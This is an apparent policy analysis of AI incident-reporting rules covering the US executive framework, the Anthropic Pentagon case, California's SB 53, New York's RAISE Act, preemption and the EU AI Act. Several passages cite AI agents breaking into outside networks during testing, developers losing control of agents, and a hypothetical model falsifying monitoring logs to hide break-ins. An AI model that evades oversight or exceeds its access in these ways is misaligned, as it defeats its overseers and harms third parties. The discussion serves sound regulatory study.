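The administration had considered a longer review. Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* reports that the original draft allowed up to 90 days of access, while technology companies wanted 14. The White House nearly signed a version in late May but pulled back after David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the president to warn that it would slow innovation. Accounts differ on how much the order changed after that. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the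 shelved draft "nearly identical" to the signed order, while MeriTalk's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order Seeking Oversight of Frontier Models* describes the signed order as narrower. Both could be right if they were comparing the signed order with different drafts.

### The unpublished framework and who has joined

The White House finished the framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10.

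Public knowledge of the framework comes from people briefed at a White House meeting on August 4. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the review, the government would keep a model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access, and log everyone who used it. Officials from several offices would take part.

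In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) understood the limit on employees to apply to the developer's own staff. If that is right, the framework would partly address the danger from models still in development, which release rules miss. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face while the company was still testing an unreleased model. But the administration encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, and by then a developer may have been using the model internally for months.

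There is no official list of participants. Nolan reports that the companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement, and AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia as taking part. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted a week later that the administration had not said when testing would begin. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any developer has submitted a model under the framework.

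CAISI's testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from August 2024, under Biden. CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes these agreements as providing for tests before deployment. The two older agreements have outlasted the compulsory reporting program that began in the same year, because both sides still wanted them.

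In September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a separate document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord calls for each company to have internal safety controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The auditor's findings go to the committee, and none of these steps involves a report to the government. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new regulatory requirements.

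Officials and the companies met on December 3 to set deadlines. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. A company that misses these deadlines breaks no law, but the Federal Trade Commission could sue it for deception if it misled customers about what it had done.

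### Pressure on companies that say no

A developer that stays out of the June framework faces no fine, but critics doubt that the framework is really voluntary. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", as Nolan reports. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* suggests that the review could affect release schedules and which products businesses buy. If customers start asking whether the government has tested a model, a developer may join just to keep those customers.

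Companies had some influence over the terms. The review period fell from 90 days to 30, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the order "gets the balance right". The White House has also publicly pressed companies to cooperate. In June it called on Meta to submit its models, as other developers had done, according to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026).

The government has more leverage over developers that sell to it, because an agency can make test results or incident reports a condition of a contract. The Procurement Act of 1949, which covers policies for economical and efficient purchasing, lets a president order agencies to include such terms. In 2022 and 2023, however, several federal appeals courts found that Biden had probably exceeded his power under the Act by requiring contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19. A duty to report failures in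 a model the government is buying is much more closely connected to purchasing than the vaccine requirement was, and it would be easier to defend than a duty to report on every model the company trains.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The most severe use of this leverage so far was over military use of a model, not reporting. Anthropic refused a contract that would let the War Department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare. On March 3, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth determined that the company was a supply-chain risk to national security. The department canceled its contracts with Anthropic and prohibited other contractors from using it as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose hundreds of millions or billions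 of dollars.

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in August, finding that the designation under a defense procurement law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the government on September 25 in a case concerning the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority required only a reasonable determination and resolved ambiguities in the government's favor because national security was at stake. The majority did not dispute Lin's view that the other statute requires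 a bad motive, but held that the 2018 Act does not. Judge Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 Act also requires one.

The administration argues that the military cannot depend on a supplier that may refuse a lawful mission. It produced evidence that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms of use. Judge Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Writing for a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses.

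This is a convincing reason not to buy Claude for combat, but a weaker one for immediately designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic pointed out that the department wanted the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while barring other contractors from using it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, and that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals.

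On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of December 5, the court does not appear to have ruled on the request. In the meantime, the department can keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts, but the ruling does not bar them from the rest of the government.

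Suppose the department designated another developer for refusing to submit a model for testing. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, the department would not have to prove a bad motive, and it could plausibly argue that an untested model in a weapons system is a risk. The developer's best defense would be evidence that officials were really punishing it for criticizing the framework. Participation is therefore meaningfully voluntary for a company with no federal business, but much less so for one that sells to the military or its contractors.

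### How long each arrangement lasts

The table compares six ways of obtaining reports from developers. The times are rough estimates and leave out lawsuits.

| Arrangement | Who can end it | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Either side | Notice, if the agreement requires it | Days |
| Procurement term | The agency; the developer can decline the next contract | Change or end the contract, or let it run out | Weeks for one contract; longer for a clause that regulations require |
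| Executive order | The president | Sign a new order | One day |
| One-off survey | The agency; sometimes OMB | Withdraw the questions or the approval | Days; otherwise it ends once companies have answered |
| Final rule | The agency, or Congress if the rule is recent | Proposal, comments and a reasoned repeal, or a vote under the Congressional Review Act | About a year or more; a few months through Congress |
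| Statute | Congress | A new law, with the president's signature or over a veto | Months to years, unless the statute has an expiry date |

A reporting requirement can outlast the executive order that led to it. If an order tells agencies to put a reporting term in their contracts, revoking the order means they no longer have to add the term to new contracts, but it does not change contracts already signed. A developer would still owe reports until the agency waived the term or the contract ended. A survey also outlasts the order that prompted it. The 2024 survey of AI developers would have remained in effect after its order was revoked in January 2025 if answers had still been due.

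Suppose a president who opposes AI reporting takes office on January 20, 2029. The president could revoke an executive order that afternoon. A final rule that took effect in 2027 would be too old for Congress to overturn under the Congressional Review Act, so the new administration might propose a repeal that summer and finish it in 2030. Developers would still be legally required to report until then. An administration that wants a reporting rule to last should therefore finish it well before the final summer of a presidential term.

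### Weakening a duty without repealing it

A president who cannot end a duty quickly can often weaken it. The first step is to order the agency to reconsider the rule. That order takes a day to sign, but it does not suspend the rule, and courts have required agencies to justify suspensions. Where officials could not finish a rescission immediately, Trump's order of January 23, 2025 directed them to grant every exemption the existing rules allowed in the meantime. Drafters of a reporting rule should assume that a hostile administration will use any waiver clause in it.

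The White House can also hold back a rule before it takes effect. Under a 1993 executive order, OMB reviews significant rules before agencies publish them. The review normally lasts up to 90 days but can be extended. OMB was still reviewing the overdue cyber incident rule in November 2026. A lawsuit to force an agency to finish a rule required by statute may take a year or more. OMB can also refuse to renew its approval of a data collection.

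Staff cuts remove the people who read the reports while leaving the legal duty to report intact. Agencies must generally give employees 60 days' notice of a layoff, so a president could empty a small reporting office within a few months. NCES, the education statistics agency, lost most of its staff before it ran the college admissions survey. Congress can partly protect a reporting office by funding it separately in statute, because the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 restricts a president's power to withhold money that Congress has provided. But separate funding does not guarantee that an administration will hire people who can interpret a test of a model's hacking skills.

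Declining to enforce a rule is the fastest way to undo it, and courts usually will not review that decision. The Commerce Department made the AI diffusion rule ineffective just by telling its officials not to enforce it. The next administration can reverse that instruction just as quickly, but lost expertise takes longer to replace, and developers may have deleted test results they never had to submit.

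## State reporting laws and federal attempts to override them

California's reporting mandate for frontier developers is already in force, and New York's and Illinois's take effect in January 2027. A president cannot revoke a state statute, delay it for White House review or cut the staff who enforce it, but in December 2025 President Trump ordered his administration to fight state AI laws by other means.

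### Why a state can regulate a developer based elsewhere

States have a general power, called the police power, to protect the health, safety and welfare of their residents. This power extends to out-of-state companies that do business in the state, so a California developer that sells subscriptions in New York must expect to follow New York law on those sales.

A state would have a weak legal claim to reports from a developer that had no office, customers or computers there. New York's law avoids most of this problem because it covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. California's law has no such clause, but several of the largest developers have their headquarters in California.

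### California's SB 53

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A covered developer is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident". The statute recognizes four kinds:

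- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The last kind does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit that behavior. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

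These definitions leave a lot out. If a foreign government steals the weights of a leading model and nobody gets hurt, the developer does not have to report the theft. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require the developer to report it.

The developer must report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Under the codified text on Counsel Stack, the report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

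Incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law, but the office and the attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. Large developers must also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The office must limit access to those summaries to staff with a specific need to know. Members of the public can also report incidents (CalMatters, 2025).

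Under California's SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. These penalties probably do not grow with each day of delay, as the FRONTIER Act's would. SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a new laboratory that trains an enormous model before it has much revenue must report incidents but faces no fine under the law if it doesn't.

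### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the condition that the legislature amend it, and she signed the final version on March 27, 2026. The original bill capped penalties at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP. The final caps are $1 million and $3 million. The amendment also replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with one based on revenue, as in California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

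The biggest remaining difference is the 72-hour deadline. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a memo, issued when Hochul first signed the bill, that describes the 72 hours as running from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. The legislature's 2025 bill also started the clock when the developer knew enough to form a reasonable belief that one had occurred. If the clock starts only at a determination, companies that investigate slowly get more time to report.

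New York also sends reports to a different kind of agency, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. The office can write rules, and large developers will fund it, so a hostile legislature would find it harder to cut off its money than if it depended on yearly appropriations. Before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, large developers must also file a statement with the department that identifies the company and, if it is privately held, its owners, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

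| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Compute threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Large developer | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | More than $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Standard deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
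| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general |

### One incident under both laws

Suppose a large developer uses its own model to write software, and the model starts falsifying the logs that staff use to monitor it, although nobody is testing it for deception. The example assumes that New York interprets "critical safety incident" as California does and starts the reporting period when the company makes a determination.

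| Hours since the first alarm | Date and time | What happens or falls due |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monday, January 11, 2027, 9 a.m. | An engineer notices that some logs are wrong |
| 30 | Tuesday, January 12, 3 p.m. | The company confirms that the model changed the logs to hide break-ins at outside networks, and decides that this is a critical safety incident. Both standard deadlines start |
| 49 | Wednesday, January 13, 10 a.m. | Staff find that the model can still control equipment in a hospital. California's 24-hour deadline starts |
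| 73 | Thursday, January 14, 10 a.m. | **California:** the company must have told the police or another appropriate authority |
| 102 | Friday, January 15, 3 p.m. | **New York:** report due at the Department of Financial Services |
| 390 | Wednesday, January 27, 3 p.m. | **California:** report due at the Office of Emergency Services |

If New York's deadline ran from when the company reasonably believed an incident had occurred, and the wrong logs were enough to support that belief, the New York report would be due on Thursday at 9 a.m., and a careful company would plan for that deadline.

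New York requires the same four items as California, according to the text IRMI reproduces, so a developer could write one report for both states. If California dropped its requirement, the developer would save almost nothing because it would still have to investigate and write the report for New York.

The company might have neither duty if it had been testing whether the model would deceive its monitors, because the deception would then not count. The break-ins alone would count only if they hurt someone or caused catastrophic harm.

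### What the California law has produced so far

California officials said OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, blames its narrowness on Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed a broader bill in 2024.

The public does not know how many incidents companies have reported. The Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymized yearly summaries starting in 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). No penalty case under SB 53 appears to have become public.

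California learned more by using older legal powers. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach in August 2026, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in late September, and sued the company in San Francisco on November 16. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That was more than the company had disclosed publicly.

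The suit alleges a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000, so an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter far more.

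The case also shows the limits of investigating without a reporting duty. Bonta knew to ask about the breach because OpenAI had disclosed it, and he accuses the company of stonewalling after that. OpenAI has now asked California for a broader law that would require developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could breach a third party's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

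In September 2026 California Governor Newsom signed two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, that set up a framework for independent AI auditors and a state registry of those auditors. The bills partly address a criticism in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), that SB 53 gives the state no systematic way to check whether companies comply. On November 18 his administration recommended wider incident reporting, mandatory outside testing and a power to order the emergency shutdown of a model (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The legislature has not enacted these recommendations.

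### The order of December 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), on December 11, 2025. It calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and directs several actions against state AI laws.

The attorney general had to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Justice Department announced the task force in an internal memo on January 9, 2026. According to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, the memo lists three grounds for challenging a state law: it is illegal, it unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, or existing federal regulations override it.

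The order required the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including any that compel developers to disclose or report information in a way that would violate the First Amendment. Reporting mandates were therefore an intended target.

The order also directs the department to withhold some of the money in a $42.5 billion broadband program from states with such laws, and tells other agencies to consider similar conditions on their grants. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that the broadband condition covers only "non-deployment" funds, meaning money that a state does not need for building networks.

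Two independent commissions also received instructions. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when federal law on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers.

Finally, the order asked White House advisers to draft a bill for Congress. According to Moore & Van Allen, the bill was to leave some state laws in place, including those on child safety and states' own use of AI, but incident reporting was not among the listed exemptions.

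### Why the order leaves state law in force

The Constitution makes itself, federal statutes and treaties supreme over state law. An executive order can displace state law only if it draws on one of these, usually a statute that gives the president power over the subject. Executive Order 14365 cites only the president's authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States", and no statute gives a president general power over state AI laws.

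The Supreme Court rejected a stronger claim in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). An international court had ruled that the United States must reconsider the convictions of 51 Mexican citizens because officials had not told them of their right to contact their consulate. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum telling state courts to comply. Texas refused, and the Supreme Court sided with it 6–3, holding that the president could not make a treaty obligation binding on the states when Congress had not implemented it. Trump's order has a weaker basis than Bush's memorandum because it rests on a policy preference rather than an international obligation.

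Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* also concludes that creating the task force changed no company's obligations. The task force has to win in court, and a court will ask which federal law the state has violated.

The funding condition does not suspend state laws either, since a state can keep its law by giving up the money. Congress can attach conditions to grants if they are clear, related to the program and not coercive. Rural broadband is only loosely related to reports of AI accidents. A president also cannot add conditions that Congress did not authorize, as the Ninth Circuit held in 2018 when Trump tried to withhold grants from cities that limited cooperation with immigration officials. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, has said he will sue if the administration withdraws his state's funds, according to MS NOW's *Justice Department launches “task force”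 to attack state regulation of AI*.

### What an act of Congress could do

Congress could end state AI incident reporting requirements by statute, because it has the power to regulate interstate commerce and a valid federal statute prevails over any state law that conflicts with it. Which state requirements the statute displaced would depend on its wording.

A federal ceiling replaces state duties, including stricter ones. The June 2026 draft of what became the FRONTIER Act would have "federalized" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois and set a reporting deadline of 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent danger, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). If "federalized" meant that the federal deadlines replaced the states' own, New York's 72-hour deadline would have become 15 days.

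A federal floor displaces only weaker state laws. If federal law required reports within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, it would displace California's 15-day deadline. It might also displace New York's deadline, if that period starts later. A state could still require reports within 24 hours.

If Congress required reports without including a clause on state law, both state laws would probably survive. Courts find an implied conflict when a company cannot obey both the state and federal laws, or when the state law obstructs the federal one. A developer can obey two deadlines by meeting the earlier one. But a state could not make a developer hand over classified test results.

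To preempt state AI laws, Congress has to regulate developers rather than state legislatures. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting, because Congress may not give orders to state lawmakers. A federal law that only prohibited states from regulating AI would be open to the same objection. Drafters can avoid it by giving developers a federal right to build models subject only to federal rules.

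### What an agency could do

A valid federal agency rule can override state law, as a federal statute can, but the agency needs authority from Congress. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court blocked the FCC from overriding state rules on how telephone companies depreciated their equipment. The Court held that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress grants it that power.

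The FCC's proposed reporting standard faces a serious problem because the FCC regulates communication by wire and radio, and an AI model is not obviously either. In 2019, a federal appeals court struck down the FCC's nationwide ban on state net-neutrality laws. The FCC had just decided that it lacked authority to impose net-neutrality rules on broadband, and the court held that it therefore could not stop states from imposing them. If the FCC has no power to make AI developers report, it would likewise be unable to stop states from requiring reports. The FCC does not appear to have adopted a standard for AI.

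The Federal Trade Commission has broader authority over companies, but a policy statement is not a binding rule and cannot displace a statute. A Commerce Department rule under section 705 of the Defense Production Act could require federal reports, but the section does not make those reports a substitute for state ones.

### What the dormant Commerce Clause could do

The task force's other main legal argument rests on the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have inferred that states may not unduly interfere with that commerce even if Congress has passed no law on the subject.

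*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made such challenges harder to win. California voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. California raises few pigs, so farmers in other states would bear nearly all the cost. The producers argued that a state may not control business practices outside its borders, and that the law's costs far outweighed its benefits. They did not claim that it favored Californian farmers.

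The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the first argument as a general rule. Many state laws affect conduct in other states, and most of the laws the Court had struck down in earlier cases protected local businesses.

Under an older test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), courts strike down even a neutral law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The producers lost 5–4, but the majority disagreed about why. Three of the five thought judges could not weigh money against moral concern for animals. The other two and all four dissenters retained the balancing test, so a challenger can still use it.

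SB 53 should pass each part of the dormant Commerce Clause test. It treats developers from every state alike, and many of the developers it burdens are Californian. It applies to training in a Texas data center, but after *Ross* that alone does not make it invalid. It might be invalid as applied to a developer with no connection to California.

Balancing would also favor the state. If all 50 states required their own incident report, and each took 20 hours to prepare at $300 an hour, one incident would cost a developer $300,000, or 0.06% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. Protection from cyberattacks is also a more conventional local benefit than the welfare of pigs in Iowa. The challenge would be stronger if states made contradictory demands, such as one requiring a developer to preserve a dangerous model as evidence and another requiring it to delete the model, but a developer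 can meet two different reporting deadlines.

The First Amendment is a greater danger to the parts of these laws that make companies publish their views on risk.

### Federal lawsuits and bills by December 2026

The federal government does not appear to have sued to stop SB 53 or the RAISE Act. In August 2026 the Justice Department supported xAI's lawsuit against Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools by filing a statement of interest, which gives the court the government's views without making the government a party (Raw Story 2026, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*). In July, a federal proposal against state AI laws cited a Colorado ban on "algorithmic discrimination" that the state had already repealed (Sequeira 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). Neither action concerned incident reports.

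The federal government has won lawsuits challenging state laws when Congress had already legislated in detail. In 2012, it persuaded the Supreme Court to strike down most of the disputed parts of an Arizona immigration law because federal statutes already regulated the same matters. Congress has not passed a comparable statute on AI.

The Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and supporters failed to attach a similar measure to that year's defense bill. In March 2026 the White House again asked Congress to override state AI laws it considered burdensome. A draft bill in June would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. According to Lau and colleagues, Representative Trahan's planned rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would override only state laws less stringent than the federal one. No preemption bill had become law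 by December 5.

### One national standard or many state laws

Supporters of a single standard have a good argument about emergencies. A model that breaks into computers can do so across state lines, and the agencies best able to warn the whole country are federal. Federal officials can also compare a report with classified intelligence, which a state emergency office or banking regulator usually cannot do. Every extra form takes time from the people containing the incident.

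Supporters of preemption also object to letting one state set policy for everyone. A developer cannot easily train one model for California and another for Ohio, so California's rules affect people who cannot vote there. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, warned of "50 different state regulatory regimes" (AP, *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*, 2026). Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a group that favors light regulation of technology, argues that waiting will make preemption harder as more states pass different laws (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, 2026).

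Defenders of state action point out that no federal duty exists to replace the state ones. If Congress had passed the ten-year ban in 2025, no government in the United States would now have a standing right to hear about a critical safety incident at a frontier developer. States can also correct mistakes quickly. New York rewrote its law before it took effect, and California proposed wider reporting within four months of the Hugging Face breach. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that California's experience can give Congress evidence for a better federal law.

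State laws also keep reporting requirements enforceable when a new president opposes them. An administration can stop enforcing a federal mandate, but it cannot order New York's attorney general to drop a case. Some Republicans support state regulation too. Texas, which Republicans govern, passed its own AI law with support from both parties.

The two sides are closer on incident reports than on AI regulation in general. New York's office can accept a federal law or federal guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting, according to Davis Polk, and California's law has a similar clause. If Congress or an agency created an adequate federal reporting standard, both states could let developers file only the federal report. Developers would get much of the uniformity they want without preemption, and the state duties would remain if a later administration abandoned the federal standard.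 However, each state would decide whether the federal standard was adequate, so companies that want certainty would still prefer an act of Congress.

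## Reporting duties in the European Union and other jurisdictions

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains several of the reporting duties that Congress is still debating. Developers of the largest general-purpose models must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, when a model crosses a compute threshold, and must report serious incidents. A separate reporting duty covers "high-risk" systems, which are AI products for sensitive uses such as hiring or running a power grid.

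| | Threshold notice (Article 52) | Model incidents (Article 55) | High-risk system incidents (Article 73) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ operations, or the developer learns that it will | A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | A serious incident involving a high-risk system |
| Deadline | Two weeks | "Without undue delay" | 15 days; 10 for a death; two for a critical-infrastructure failure or widespread infringement |
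| Recipient | The Commission | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same | National law decides; the same as for models where the AI Office enforces |
| Start date | August 2025 | August 2025 | In practice, December 2027 or August 2028 |

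### Notice of a large model

The Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose unusual capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. *Article 51* presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

The two-week notice period can start before training does. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, which reproduces part of the Act's preamble, explains that developers allocate computing power well in advance. The 120,000-chip cluster from the earlier example, which performs 4.8 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second, would pass 10²⁵ operations about 58 hours into a run. If the developer committed the cluster on April 5 to a run starting on September 1, its notice would be due on April 19. But a developer that started a run the day after deciding on it could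 be almost two weeks into training before the notice was due.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the notice to include only the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required much more, including details of security measures and red-team results.

A developer can argue in its notice that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. This power partly solves the problem that a dangerous model can stay below a compute threshold if it is trained more efficiently. Once six months have passed since a designation, a developer with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider it. The Commission must publish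 a list of the models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

### Serious incidents involving models

Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents and possible ways to correct them. The Act's definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers an event or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

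- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition therefore does not cover a model that deceives its testers without causing such harm, though the developer might have to report the deception in California.

"Without undue delay" is also vague. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary for developers, sets fixed deadlines instead. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, companies that sign the Code have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other kinds of serious harm. The five-day category includes the theft of model weights, which California requires companies to report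 only if someone is hurt.

The initial report covers what happened, who suffered harm, which model was involved and how the developer responded. The developer then sends updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must analyze the root cause and include any related patterns, such as data on near misses. The developer must keep its records for at least five years.

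Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the Code in 2025. If Anthropic's first three break-ins were serious enough to require a report, its initial report to the AI Office would have been due on July 29. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face involved an unreleased model, but act legal notes that the Code's commitments apply throughout a model's life. The Act's definition of a serious incident might not have covered either company's incidents, since it is unclear whether they caused any of the four listed harms.

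The Code also asks signatories to prepare a safety report on each model before release and give it to the AI Office. The report includes the results of the developer's risk assessment, so it serves as a capability report. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025. A company that does not sign must still obey Article 55 and show in some other way that it complies.

The Commission has told developers that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This is weaker protection than Representative Moran's bill would give, because it does not prevent the Commission from using the report as evidence. The EU's fines give companies a much stronger reason to comply than American state laws do. According to RiskTemplate (2026), the power to fine model developers begins on August 2, 2026. A company with €20 billion in yearly turnover could be fined up to €600 million, while California's maximum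 is $1 million per violation.

### Serious incidents involving high-risk systems

Article 73 applies to the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it or sells it under its own name. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused, or probably caused, a serious incident. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets final deadlines, which run from the day the provider learns of the incident. The deadline can instead run from the day the deployer (the organization using the system) learns of it. The provider may submit an incomplete initial report if it needs more time to gather the facts.

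After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. That rule would be worth copying in an American law, since a developer can retrain or delete a model within hours.

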